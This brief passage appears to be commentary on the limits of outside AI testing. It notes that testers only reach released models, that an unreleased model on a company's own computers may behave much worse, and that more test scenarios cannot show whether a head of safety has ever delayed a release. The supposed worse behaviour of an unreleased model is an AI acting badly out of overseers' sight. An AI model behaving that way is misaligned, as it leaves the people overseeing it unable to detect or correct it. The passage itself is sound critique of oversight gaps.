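Outside tests cover only the models that testers can access. An unreleased model running on the company's own computers may behave much worse. Running more test scenarios also won't show whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release.
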